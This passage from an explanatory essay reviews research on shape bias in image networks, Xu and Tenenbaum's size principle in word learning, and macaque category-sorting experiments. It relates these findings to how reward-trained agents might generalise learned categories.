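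Simplicity also depends on the task, as the easily recognised symbols in Brown and Young's mazes suggest, and the simplest cue may be one that researchers have not listed. When Scimeca and colleagues repeated their test with photographs of faces, networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. None of the three fully explained the networks' high accuracy on the training combinations, so the researchers suspect a fourth cue that they had not labelled.

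### Vision transformers and training with language

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and let each square draw on information from any other. Some also learn from text, such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. Burgert and colleagues ran their tests on both kinds.

| | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|
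| ViT, a standard vision transformer | 64% | 92% |
| Swin | 71% | 91% |
| DeiT | 73% | 93% |
| CLIP | 76% | 95% |
| People | 76% | 98% |

CLIP came closest to people, but the standard vision transformer did barely better than the ResNet-50 with modern training, which kept 62% and 87%. Being able to connect distant squares does not by itself make a transformer much less dependent on local shape.

Preferences also change during training. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) followed one CLIP-style model and found that its texture bias on the cue-conflict pictures was strongest early in training and then declined. We would expect this if simple local cues came first, although this network went on to learn other cues.

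CLIP's results alone can't show that language made the difference, because its training pictures were different too. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, made a better-controlled comparison by adding language to ordinary training on labelled pictures. In one version, a language model turned a short description of each class into a list of numbers. The image network then incurred a penalty whenever the similarities between its own representations differed from the similarities between the descriptions:

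total loss = classification loss + λ × mean of (picture similarity − description similarity)²

The mean runs over all pairs of pictures in a batch, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A second version passed each picture's representation through a frozen part of a language model before the classifier. On pictures with conflicting cues, both versions classified by shape more often than the ordinary network did. The first version gives clearer evidence for an effect of language, since the second also changed the network's structure and training algorithm.

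Language guidance had a limited benefit when a misleading cue was strong. Gowda and colleagues trained networks on pictures of water birds against water and land birds against land, then tested them on mismatched pictures. The ordinary network recognised 13% of water birds on land, while the two language-guided networks recognised 18% and 20%. In another test, each class of training pictures had its own colour tint. Accuracy on the test pictures was 16% without language guidance and 18% or 19% with it.

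Language isn't necessary for a preference for shape, either. The DINOv2 vision transformers, which learn from images without labels or captions, showed a clear preference for shape in Kim and colleagues' test, as did the CLIP-style models.

### Recognising whole shapes

A network could prefer shape in all these tests while relying only on pieces of outline. Doshi and colleagues designed pictures that can't be distinguished this way. They adapted an image generator to produce 16 square tiles that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same tiles, a network can't tell them apart by local detail alone.

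There were 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network earned credit for a pair only if it named both animals correctly, which would happen by guessing about once in 81 attempts. Unlike the score on the cue-conflict test, this score cannot rise because a network becomes worse at using texture.

| | Both animals correct | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 33-pixel windows | 5.5% | 61.3% |
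| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on pictures alone | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures and text | 77.8% | 75.0% |

SigLIP solved 56 pairs and the label-trained transformer solved 17, although they have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. Some of this gap may be due to method, because SigLIP matched each picture to a written category name, while the label-trained transformer used its ImageNet classifier. A standard ResNet-50 solved 12 pairs, and the best networks approached the human score.

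Training methods that raise the cue-conflict score did little to help networks with the rearranged animals. Networks trained on repainted pictures had a much higher shape bias than their ordinary counterparts but were hardly better at this test. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. A higher shape score is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises whole shapes. This also complicates the case for the newer test by Kim and colleagues, who validated it partly by showing that such training methods increased the preference for shape.

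Doshi and colleagues traced the ability to long-range connections. They restricted DINOv2 so that, in one layer at a time, each square could draw information only from squares one or two steps away. Doing this in the middle layers greatly reduced the model's score. Cutting off only the nearby squares had little effect.

They also compared representations, which shows more directly what a network treats as alike. In the last layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with text, two wolves made from different tiles were more similar than a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles. In ResNet-50, the wolf and elephant with the same tiles were more similar at every layer. An agent that used this ResNet-50 as its encoder and was rewarded for approaching one of these wolves might generalize to the elephant made from the same tiles before it generalized to another wolf.

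## One Dalmatian or three: how broad a learned category becomes

An agent that recognises wolves by their overall shape might go on to seek only wolves, any member of the dog family, or any animal. Every wolf belongs to all three categories, so further rewards for wolves can't rule any of them out. People face the same ambiguity when they learn a new word, yet they settle on how broad its meaning is after a few examples. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) measured how people do this and proposed a mathematical explanation. Their explanation depends on an assumption about where the examples come from, which often fails for an agent that learns from reward.

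In the first experiment, 22 students helped a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language. On each trial they saw one or three photographs with a made-up name ("Here are three feps") and picked out the other feps from 24 test photographs. The examples were animals, vegetables or vehicles. In the animal trials, the students saw one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three different dogs, or three different animals (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig). The test photographs always included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals.

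Xu and Tenenbaum also tested three- and four-year-olds with toys. In their second experiment with children, the experimenter held up ten toys and asked about each, "Is this a fep?" The table shows how often adults and children accepted objects outside the narrowest category. The labels describe the animal trials, but the figures are averages over all three domains. The children in this experiment saw terriers instead of Dalmatians.

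| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The adults accepted other dogs as "feps" 76% of the time after seeing one Dalmatian but only 16% of the time after seeing three, although three Dalmatians are also consistent with "fep" meaning dog. The children narrowed their guesses too. When they saw only one toy, the experimenter named it three times, so they heard the word as often as the children who saw three. Hearing the word more often therefore can't explain the difference.

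### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation is that three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant dog, because someone choosing dogs at random would probably have included another breed. If "fep" means Dalmatian, every example has to be a Dalmatian.

To make this precise, they give each candidate category h a prior probability P(h), which is how plausible it is as a meaning before the learner sees any examples. If the category has |h| members and someone draws examples from it at random, each member has a 1/|h| chance of being the one drawn. The probability of drawing a particular series of n examples is then 1/|h|ⁿ, or zero if any of them falls outside the category. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers:

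P(h | examples) = P(h) × 1/|h|ⁿ ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidate categories)

The chance that the word covers a new object is the total probability of the categories that contain the object. The term 1/|h|ⁿ favours small categories, and does so more strongly with each example. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

Suppose there are 500 animals, including 50 dogs, 10 of which are Dalmatians. A learner considers only these three categories and initially thinks a new word probably means something as broad as "dog".

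| Category | Size | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 20% | 61.7% | 97.7% |
| Dogs | 50 | 60% | 37.0% | 2.3% |
| Animals | 500 | 20% | 1.2% | less than 0.001% |

After one Dalmatian, the chance that the word covers other dogs is about 38% (37.0% for "dog" plus 1.2% for "animal"). After three, it is about 2%. There are five times as many dogs as Dalmatians, so each example multiplies the odds of "Dalmatian" against "dog" by five, from 1:3 at the start to 5:3 after one example and 125:3 after three. Three dogs of different breeds would have ruled out "Dalmatian" and left "dog" 3,000 times as probable as "animal".

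The size principle alone can't explain how a learner generalises. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner that gave every possible set of objects the same prior would always favour the set containing only the examples. On the imaginary farm, that would be "wheat, carrots, pumpkins and nothing else". To generalise at all, a learner has to consider some categories much more plausible than others from the start.

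Xu and Tenenbaum estimated people's priors from the students' ratings of how similar the pictures were. A clustering program turned the ratings into a tree of nested groups, and groups that stood out clearly from their neighbours received higher priors. The researchers used the average dissimilarity within a group in place of its number of members, which nobody knows for real dogs. The model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the adults' average choices, and at 0.99 when the researchers made the basic-level categories (dog, pepper and truck) ten times as plausible. This extra preference did not improve the fit to the children's choices, so adults may acquire it through experience with words.

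When Xu and Tenenbaum removed the size principle from the model, it no longer generalized more narrowly from three Dalmatians than from one. Neither did a simple network with a Hebbian learning rule. Every Dalmatian activated the network's "dog" and "animal" units as well as its "Dalmatian" unit, so the word became associated with all three equally. Xu and Tenenbaum simulated only the Hebbian network, but they argue that ordinary neural networks trained by correcting errors have the same limitation, because they too learn from how often inputs and outputs occur together.

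### When the learner picks the examples

The size principle assumes roughly what happens when a teacher who knows what "fep" means points out some feps. An agent learning from reward usually tries objects based on its own policy and what is nearby, and receives a reward if the object belongs to the category. Once it has tried a Dalmatian, a reward is certain under all three candidate categories, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. The likelihood is 1 for every category that fits the outcome and 0 for every category that doesn't, whatever their sizes.

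The table uses the same priors as before. It shows what an ideal learner should conclude if it chooses its own examples.

| What the agent has tried | Dalmatians | Dogs | Animals | Chance that other dogs earn a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| One Dalmatian, rewarded | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Three Dalmatians, rewarded | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Three Dalmatians, rewarded, and a cat, unrewarded | 25% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
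| Three Dalmatians, rewarded, and a poodle, unrewarded | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To learn that a category is narrow, the agent has to try something just outside it. Three hundred rewarded Dalmatians would leave the chance at 80%, but one unrewarded poodle brings it down to zero. An unrewarded cat rules out only "animals", and an unrewarded traffic cone would rule out nothing, because none of the three categories contains it.

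If the agent tried animals at random, the chance that its first three would all be Dalmatians is 1 in 125,000. That chance is the same whichever category earns the reward, so such a run is no evidence about the category.

However, the designers' choice of training objects could be evidence. If they filled a maze with Dalmatians because they wanted the agent to fetch Dalmatians, a learner that knew this could apply the size principle. An update rule such as REINFORCE can't use that fact, because nothing in the rule represents why an object was there. The rule also doesn't calculate these probabilities, so the table describes what the evidence supports and does not predict what a network will do.

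People seem to consider who chose the examples. In another experiment, Xu and Tenenbaum had a teacher name three nearly identical objects for some learners. For others, the teacher named one object and asked them to find two more, promising children a sticker if they got both right. These learners had good reason to choose objects that closely resembled the first, and the teacher confirmed their choices. Both groups ended up with three similar examples, but those who had chosen their own extended the word more broadly. Their situation closely resembles that of an agent rewarded for each correct choice.

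*Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) reports five attempts to repeat this result. The first three found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The last two, which used objects more like the originals, did find one, and Lewis and Frank recruited 500 people for the final experiment. The effect is probably real, but when they combined their results with the original ones, they estimated the difference at 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the original estimate for adults.

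### The order of the trials

The narrowing also depends on how the examples are shown. In 2011, another group of psychologists showed people the three Dalmatians one at a time instead of side by side, and the effect reversed. People accepted other dogs more often after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. The psychologists suggested that seeing objects together draws attention to their finer similarities, while seeing them in sequence leaves a more general impression. Grant, Nematzadeh and Stevenson (2016), in *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization*, built a model of word learning along these lines. It forgets specific features, such as the breed, faster than general ones, and gives less attention to word-feature pairings it has already encountered. The model reproduced both the original effect and the reversal.

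Lewis and Frank (2018) found a different cause in *Still Suspicious*. The 2011 experiments had also changed the order of the trials, so that people saw three Dalmatians before they saw one. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each, varying the timing, the order, and two smaller details of the procedure. The table shows the range of effect sizes, in standard deviations. A positive number means people accepted fewer other dogs after three Dalmatians than after one.

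| | One-example trials first | Three-example trials first |
|---|---|---|
| Examples shown together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Examples shown one at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The effect was large whenever the one-example trials came first, even if people saw the examples in sequence. When the three-example trials came first, it disappeared or slightly reversed. The order mainly changed how people responded to a single Dalmatian. They accepted fewer other dogs if they had already seen three Dalmatians. Lewis and Frank think people treated the single Dalmatian as a fourth example of the same thing. Oddly, this happened even when it had a different name from the other three. The participants may have paid little attention to the names, which they didn't need to remember.

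Timing still made some difference, since the reversal appeared only when people saw the examples one at a time. Lewis and Frank's explanation for this is speculative, and the model by Grant and colleagues may capture part of it. But in the model, timing accounts for the whole reversal, whereas people showed no such effect of timing when the one-example trials came first.

In an unpublished study, *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) avoided the problem of order by comparing different people instead of different trials. They tested 511 people online and found the original effect with both sequential and simultaneous presentation, and even when the three examples were identical.

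### Networks trained on broad and narrow names

Most image classifiers are trained on labels at only one level of generality. ImageNet has separate labels for many breeds of dog but none for dogs in general. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) examined what happens when a network also learns broader names. They compared a version of Inception trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow labels with one trained on 308 basic-level labels, such as "dog". Two other networks trained on one set of labels first, then on both together.

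The network with only narrow labels represented dogs as several clusters, while the one with basic-level labels placed the breeds in one tight cluster. The second network also separated natural things from artificial ones, although none of its labels marked that distinction.

The researchers then gave the networks a version of the Dalmatian test. They averaged the representations of the example pictures and scored each test picture by its distance from the average:

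score = e^(−n × distance) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all test pictures)

After one Dalmatian, the networks that had learned basic-level labels generalised to other dogs much as people do, but the network with only narrow labels hardly generalised to them. After three Dalmatians, the scores for other dogs fell, as they had in people.

That fall comes largely from the formula. Suppose a poodle is one unit farther from the average than another Dalmatian is. The poodle's score is e^−1, or 37%, of the Dalmatian's when n is 1, and e^−3, or 5%, when n is 3. Peterson and colleagues put n into the formula because people are known to narrow their guesses as they see more examples. Without n, the networks generalised to other dogs more than people do after three Dalmatians. The basic-level labels gave the networks a more human starting point, but the researchers built the narrowing into the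 formula.

If an agent used one of these networks as its encoder, we would expect a reward for a Dalmatian to carry over to poodles more easily when the encoder had learned the word "dog". Peterson and colleagues did not test this, and their labels included no superordinate categories, such as "animal", whose members look much less alike.

### How much visual similarity explains

*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) did include the superordinate level. Vera reanalysed data from Lewis and Frank's 12 experiments, in which 520 adults made 172,800 decisions about whether a word applied to a picture. Because the original pictures were available, Vera could run them through image networks and compare the networks' similarity measures with people's choices.

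Of the eight trained encoders, two were DINOv2 models of different sizes, two (SigLIP and OpenCLIP) had learned from pictures with text, and two (a vision transformer and a ResNet-50) had learned ImageNet labels. The other two were a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and CVCL, which was trained on video from a camera worn by one child. Vera avoided encoders that other researchers had retrained on human similarity judgements, because the retraining would have built in some agreement with people. The two controls were a ResNet-50 with random weights and the pictures' raw pixels.

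For each trial, Vera averaged the representations of the teaching examples and calculated

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the test picture's representation and the average

A picture whose representation points in the same direction as the average has a distance of 0.

Among pictures from the same domain as the examples, people were less likely to accept those that were farther from the examples, as measured by each of the eight trained encoders. This held even after Vera controlled for the type of examples and the level (subordinate, basic or superordinate) at which a picture matched them. An increase of one standard deviation in distance divided the odds of acceptance by about 24 with the smaller DINOv2 model, but by only about 1.2 with the masked autoencoder. The factor was 3 with the untrained ResNet-50, so the relationship doesn't depend entirely on what a network has learned.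 Greater distance in raw pixels was not associated with lower acceptance.

These estimates come from many people but only 24 test pictures, eight in each domain. When Vera let the effect of distance vary from picture to picture, the estimate was still negative for seven of the eight encoders, but clearly different from zero for only five. The smaller DINOv2 model, which Vera had chosen as the main encoder, was not one of the five.

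Distance did much worse at explaining the effect of the examples themselves. The next table shows how often adults accepted the superordinate matches, such as a cat or a turtle in the animal trials, and how far those pictures were from the examples on average, measured with the smaller DINOv2 model.

| Examples | Average distance | Adults' acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 0.880 | 2.6% |
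| Three Dalmatians | 0.892 | 1.1% |
| Three different dogs | 0.861 | 1.8% |
| Three different animals | 0.845 | 77.5% |

Replacing three Dalmatians with three different animals reduced the average distance by about 5% but increased acceptance about seventyfold. The distance to the nearest example and the mean of the distances to all three did not explain this increase either.

Vera then tested whether a learner could reproduce this jump by accepting everything within a fixed distance of the average. For each encoder, Vera chose the cut-off that gave the largest increase in acceptance between the two kinds of teaching. The increase ranged from 8 to 67 percentage points, compared with 76 for adults. These are the best possible results for such a rule, because Vera chose the cut-offs with hindsight and did not penalise a learner for accepting vehicles as animals.

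The best encoder, however, missed the nearest possible match to the adults by one picture. There were only 12 superordinate matches across the three domains, so 67 points corresponds to eight pictures, and the nearest possible match would have been nine.

### A cut-off that depends on the examples

A fixed cut-off ignores how varied the examples are, so Vera also tried a rule that takes this into account. It leaves out each teaching example in turn, measures how well that example fits with the others, and accepts any new picture that fits at least as well as the worst-fitting example. Three Dalmatians therefore set a strict standard, while a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig set a loose one. The table gives the results for adults and some of the networks. The first three columns show acceptance of superordinate matches in all three domains combined, although their labels describe the animal trials.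 The last column shows acceptance of pictures from the wrong domain after three different animals, vegetables or vehicles.

| | Three Dalmatians | Three different dogs | Three different animals | Wrong domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1% | 2% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 48 |
| OpenCLIP | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 1 of 48 |
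| DINOv2, larger model | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 20 of 48 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 1 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 38 of 48 |

The vision transformer broadened its category about as much as the adults did and accepted nothing from the wrong domain. It had no prior over nested categories and no information about who chose the examples. This suggests to me that visual distance can account for more of the human pattern than the fixed cut-offs imply, as long as the learner adjusts to the variety of its examples. The evidence is thin, though, because Vera designed this comparison after seeing the adults' results and it rests on a few dozen decisions per network. The vision transformer also accepted three of the 12 superordinate matches when the examples were all of one basic-level kind, such as dogs, which adults almost never did.

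Varied rewards might have a similar effect on an agent. If it were rewarded for a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, a rule like this would lead it to try a cat. But the result would depend heavily on the encoder. The larger DINOv2 model accepted as many superordinate matches as the vision transformer, but also accepted 20 pictures from the wrong domain.

Even within the right domain, those two networks disagreed on four of the 12 pictures, including a photograph of a turtle. Adults accepted the turtle in 431 of 600 sessions after three different animals, and in one of 600 after three different vehicles. The vision transformer rejected it both times, and the larger DINOv2 model accepted it both times. A designer who only counted how many superordinate matches each network accepted would have missed the difference.

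### Categories whose members look different

Vera also taught artificial learners words that joined two categories of photograph, such as "tromble" for cats and dogs and "mivor" for frogs and trucks. Each learner saw five examples of each of three words and then named new pictures, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. With the smaller DINOv2 model as the encoder, accuracy was 94% for words that covered one category, 85% for words that joined two similar categories, and 53% for words that joined the most dissimilar ones.

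The main learner represented each word by the average of its examples, and an average of frogs and trucks is not much like either. But learners that compared a new picture with individual examples, or that fitted a boundary between the words, showed the same pattern. In a larger test with 100 pairs of categories, greater distance was associated with lower accuracy for six of the eight trained encoders. Vera describes this as close to mechanical, because the learners could use only the encoder's distances.

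"Harvestable things" would be a difficult category for such a learner. Wheat, berries and ore look very different, but a player can gather all of them. The category is functional, meaning that it groups things by what they do or what someone can do with them. A taxonomic category, such as "dog" or "plant", groups them by kind. Functional categories often cut across taxonomic ones, so an agent cannot always reach the right one by making its category broader or narrower. For example, the smallest taxonomic category that includes both berries and ore would also include many things that nobody can gather.

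Xu and Tenenbaum extended their account to categories that overlap in this way, such as chairs and wooden things. They discuss a 2002 study by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell, in which people saw an irregular shape made of an unfamiliar material. Most preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. When they saw several copies of the same shape, they switched to "a blicket", as if it named a kind of object. The size principle can explain this, since several copies of one odd shape would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant only the material. But people also treated a single copy as a kind of object if they learned that its shape had a function, so knowing what a thing is for can change the category people infer even when the number of examples stays the same.

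An agent can get some information of this kind by acting. If it tries to gather a lump of ore and succeeds, it learns something that the picture alone might not have shown. But it might not use this to form a category of harvestable things. Peterson and colleagues, like Vera, tested learners that compared fixed representations of pictures and received no rewards. Brown and Young rewarded their agents, but for reaching a single combination of colour and shape at each stage. These experiments don't show what an agent would learn if it were consistently rewarded for every breed of dog, or for everything it could harvest.

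Vera proposes an experiment that would come closer. Two learners would use the same encoder and the same pictures, but only one would receive information about how narrow categories fit into broader ones. After seeing a bus, a motorcycle and a tractor with the same name, a learner that used this information should extend the name to a vehicle that looks quite different, but not to a similar-looking object that isn't a vehicle. After seeing three buses with the same name, it should apply the name only to buses. This last requirement would be too strict if the experiment used rewards instead of names and the learner chose which objects to try. Three rewarded buses fit "vehicle" as well as they fit "bus", so the agent would have no reason to stop at buses until it had tried a tractor and received no reward.

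## Monkeys rewarded with juice for sorting objects

The people in the Dalmatian experiments had talked about dogs and animals all their lives, while the maze agents had only images and rewards. A monkey in an experiment also gets only images and rewards, but its visual system is much like a person's. If it draws a category boundary where people do, that boundary can be learned without language. If it doesn't, the cause may be its lack of language or something else it lacks, such as knowing what a fire extinguisher is for.

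Evolution and years of looking at things have shaped a monkey's vision before the experiment starts, whereas the maze agents had to learn to see during theirs. A monkey is therefore more like an agent with a trained encoder.

### Dragging pictures into boxes

In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization* (eLife, 2026), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained three adult rhesus macaques on more than ten sorting rules, over about 315,000 trials. A touchscreen on the monkey's cage showed a picture and two grey boxes, and the monkey dragged the picture to one with its finger. It received juice if it chose correctly and otherwise had to wait a second or two. In both cases the picture then reappeared under the correct box. Dragging took at least half a second, which the researchers hoped would discourage impulsive choices.

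This task gives more information than the farm game did because it includes counterexamples, which the farm agent didn't have. Every picture belongs in one of two boxes, so a monkey learning "animate or inanimate" sees many inanimate things and learns where they go.

The first rule was animate or inanimate, with 96 greyscale pictures cut out from their backgrounds. All three monkeys did better than chance on the first day and reached about 90% within four to six days. They then learned five more rules at a similar pace:

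- natural or artificial
- mammal or reptile/amphibian
- monkey or other mammal
- human or monkey
- tool or electronic device

The monkeys also applied each rule to new pictures, which animals in older experiments had not always done. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* (Collet, Fize and VanRullen, 2015) describes a 1988 study in which monkeys and pigeons learned to tell pictures of animals from pictures of objects but transferred the distinction only weakly to new pictures. That study used at most 40 pairs of training pictures, which may have encouraged the animals to memorise them.

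For a larger test, Zhang and colleagues used colour photographs with natural backgrounds. They trained the monkeys on 100 photographs for each of three rules and then showed each remaining photograph once.

| Rule | Kinds of object | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 373 | 3,683 |
| Natural or artificial | 230 | 1,915 |
| Mammal or other animal | 143 | 1,668 |

The monkeys sorted 75% to 93% of the new photographs correctly. They did about as well on kinds of object missing from the 100 training photographs as on kinds that were included. For example, a monkey that had seen a dog but never a spider could usually classify a spider as animate.

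The monkeys had already learned each rule on the greyscale pictures before they saw these 100 photographs, and some of the "new" kinds may have appeared in the greyscale set. But each rule had fewer than 100 greyscale training pictures, too few to cover most of the 373 kinds in the largest test.

### What each control excludes

A monkey could sort animals from objects by looking for faces, and mammals from reptiles by looking for fur. To test for shortcuts like these, the researchers removed one cue at a time from pictures the monkeys had not been trained on.

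| Test pictures | Rule | Cue removed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Animate or inanimate | Faces and other inner detail | 73–88% |
| Cartoons | Animate or inanimate | Natural textures | 73–88% |
| Close-ups of animals | Animate or inanimate | Legs | 73–88% |
| Greyscale photographs | Natural or artificial | Colour | 81–91% |
| Photographs with distorted texture | Mammal or other animal | Fur | 70–80% |

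The range in the first three rows covers all three kinds of picture together. In every row the monkeys scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so no single cue was necessary. The monkeys may still have used all of the cues, relying on faces when they could see them and on outlines when they couldn't.

Another control tested whether the monkeys were just remembering pictures. Zhang and colleagues assigned 96 new pictures to the two boxes at random, so no rule connected the pictures in a box. To the researchers' surprise, the monkeys still learned many of the assignments, but much more slowly than they had learned the real rules.

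In a second version, the researchers randomly assigned whole kinds of object to each box, so all deer might go in the same box as all bananas. Learning was slow again, and the monkeys did worse on new pictures of the same kinds than they had under the real rules. They should have done as well here if they had learned the real rules only by memorizing which box each kind went in. Something shared by the animate things, or by the inanimate ones, must have helped them under the real rules.

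That shared property does not seem to be texture. The researchers made "texforms", scrambled pictures that keep an object's textures and local patterns but not its recognisable form. People can reliably tell which texforms came from animals, but the monkeys sorted them at chance. After about a week of training on texforms, two of the three monkeys could sort new ones, so the pictures did contain usable information that the earlier rewards had evidently not taught the monkeys to use.

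### The roasted chicken and the coiled snake

After training, the monkeys sorted some greyscale pictures almost perfectly, including those of monkeys, people and locks. They often missorted others, such as a roasted chicken, which the experimenters had classed as inanimate food, and a coiled snake. Because there were only two boxes, they must often have put the chicken with the animals and the snake with the objects.

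The monkeys had trouble sorting the chicken even though it was one of the training pictures. They had seen each of these pictures ten or more times and had been shown the correct box every time, so the errors do not come from underspecification.

I suspect the two errors have different causes. A coiled snake looks like a rope or a hose, so a monkey may fail to recognise it. A roasted chicken is still visibly a bird, but a person who hadn't been told the rule might hesitate over it too. In the larger set of photographs, the monkeys also did worse on fish than on other animals, perhaps partly because the animals in the first set were all mammals, reptiles or amphibians.

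People hesitated over many of the same pictures. They worked out each rule within 20 to 30 trials and then made almost no mistakes, so the researchers could not compare their errors with the monkeys' directly. Instead, they calculated how easy each picture was from both choices and reaction times. Their model treats a decision as a running total:

evidence after time t = d × t + accumulated noise

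The learner chooses a box when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. A picture with a large d moves the total quickly towards the correct box, which makes choices faster and more accurate. Across pictures, the values of d for monkeys and people correlated at 0.30 to 0.43, depending on the rule, so the two species tended to find the same pictures difficult, but much of the variation was not shared. In the public reviews of *A battery of image classification challenges*, one reviewer wrote that it was still unclear whether monkeys and people applied the same rules. Zhang and colleagues plan to check whether people are slow to sort the pictures that monkeys consistently get wrong.

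An earlier experiment gives some reason for doubt. Collet and colleagues asked two macaques and 15 people to pick out animals pasted onto various backgrounds. Both species did better when an animal appeared in a natural scene than in a man-made one. The researchers then replaced the scenes with visual noise that kept only the average strength of coarse and fine patterns in natural or man-made scenes. The monkeys still did better with "natural" noise behind the animals, but the people did not and may have done slightly worse. Although both species were sorting animals from objects, the monkeys were influenced by a property of the background that did not help people.

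### Rules the monkeys could only memorise

Zhang and colleagues added harder rules to find the limits of what the monkeys could learn. One separated outdoor from indoor scenes, and another separated objects larger than a chair from smaller ones, whatever their size on the screen. Two others depended on knowledge. In "Fire or water", cigarettes and fire trucks went in one box and bathtubs and paddles in the other, and none of the pictures showed actual fire or water. In "Eastern or Western", chopsticks and Chinese lanterns went in one box and violins and doughnuts in the other.

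| Rule | Monkeys, end of training | Monkeys, new pictures | Image-only networks, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor or indoor | 91% | Well above chance | Well above chance |
| Big or small | 93–94% | Well above chance | Well above chance |
| Fire or water | 77% | 46–64% | 53–75% |
| Eastern or Western | 88% | Chance | 46–60% |

People sorted the new pictures almost perfectly under all of these rules.

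The monkeys scored 88% on the Eastern and Western training pictures, nearly as high as on the indoor and outdoor scenes, but they could not sort new Eastern and Western pictures. They had probably memorised which pictures went in which box, as they had when the assignments were random. The category they learned was like "wheat, carrots, pumpkins and nothing else", the narrowest category on the imaginary farm. A designer who looked only at the training scores would have ranked Eastern or Western above fire or water and missed the monkeys' failure on new pictures.

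Wang, in *Visual Categorization*, suggests that the failure may mark where vision ends and cultural knowledge begins, but also asks whether monkeys with richer experience could learn such rules. This experiment can't answer that question, because laboratory monkeys have neither words for lanterns or violins nor experience of festivals or concerts. The people in the study were students and employees of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who would probably recognise both mooncakes and Easter eggs. People unfamiliar with one of the two cultures might find the rule much harder, even though they have language.

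### Which networks sort like monkeys?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the monkeys and people with neural networks. They passed the training pictures through each network, reduced its representations to 20 numbers per picture, and fitted a simple classifier that used those numbers to choose a box. They then tested the classifier on the new pictures the monkeys had sorted. Deep networks predicted the monkeys' choices better than measurements of brightness, colour or texture did.

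For the overall comparison, the researchers listed how well each monkey group, human group or network did on every new picture, and calculated the distance between each pair of lists:

distance = √(sum over pictures of (score of A − score of B)²)

The monkeys were closest to networks trained only on images, such as AlexNet. People were closest to CLIP and SigLIP2, which also learned from text. CLIP did better than chance on the fire-or-water and Eastern-or-Western rules. Captions often mention what an object is for and where it comes from, so a network could pick up this kind of knowledge from text.

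However, this distance depends on overall accuracy as well as on which pictures are difficult. Here is an example with invented scores for two pictures.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Distance from people | Distance from monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | – | 0.45 |
| Monkeys | 80% | 60% | 0.45 | – |
| Network A | 90% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Network B | 60% | 80% | 0.45 | 0.28 |

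Network B's scores are closer to the monkeys' than network A's, even though network B does worse on the picture the monkeys find easier. This is only because network B's scores are lower overall. Likewise, the scores of people who make almost no mistakes will be close to those of whichever network makes the fewest.

Zhang and colleagues got similar results with correlations, which ignore differences in overall accuracy. But differences between rules can still drive a correlation across all the rules. Both the monkeys and the image-only networks did badly on the two knowledge-based rules, which would make them look alike even if their errors within each rule were unrelated.

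People's resemblance to a language-trained network also doesn't show that language shaped how they see. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) used networks to predict how the brains of four people and six macaques responded to 1,000 photographs. Some were pure language models that received only captions of the photographs. In the later visual areas, the language models' average prediction score was 0.332 for people and 0.338 for macaques, while image-only networks scored 0.365 and 0.441. Macaques have no language, so something else must explain the language models' success with them. Conwell and colleagues think that captions reflect regularities in the visual world, which a brain can also learn by looking.

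Their results concern brain responses to everyday scenes, so they don't explain why monkeys failed to sort violins from chopsticks. CLIP's advantage on that rule, like its shape bias, could come from the captions it was trained on or from its different training pictures.

### Sorting mammals without the concept "mammal"

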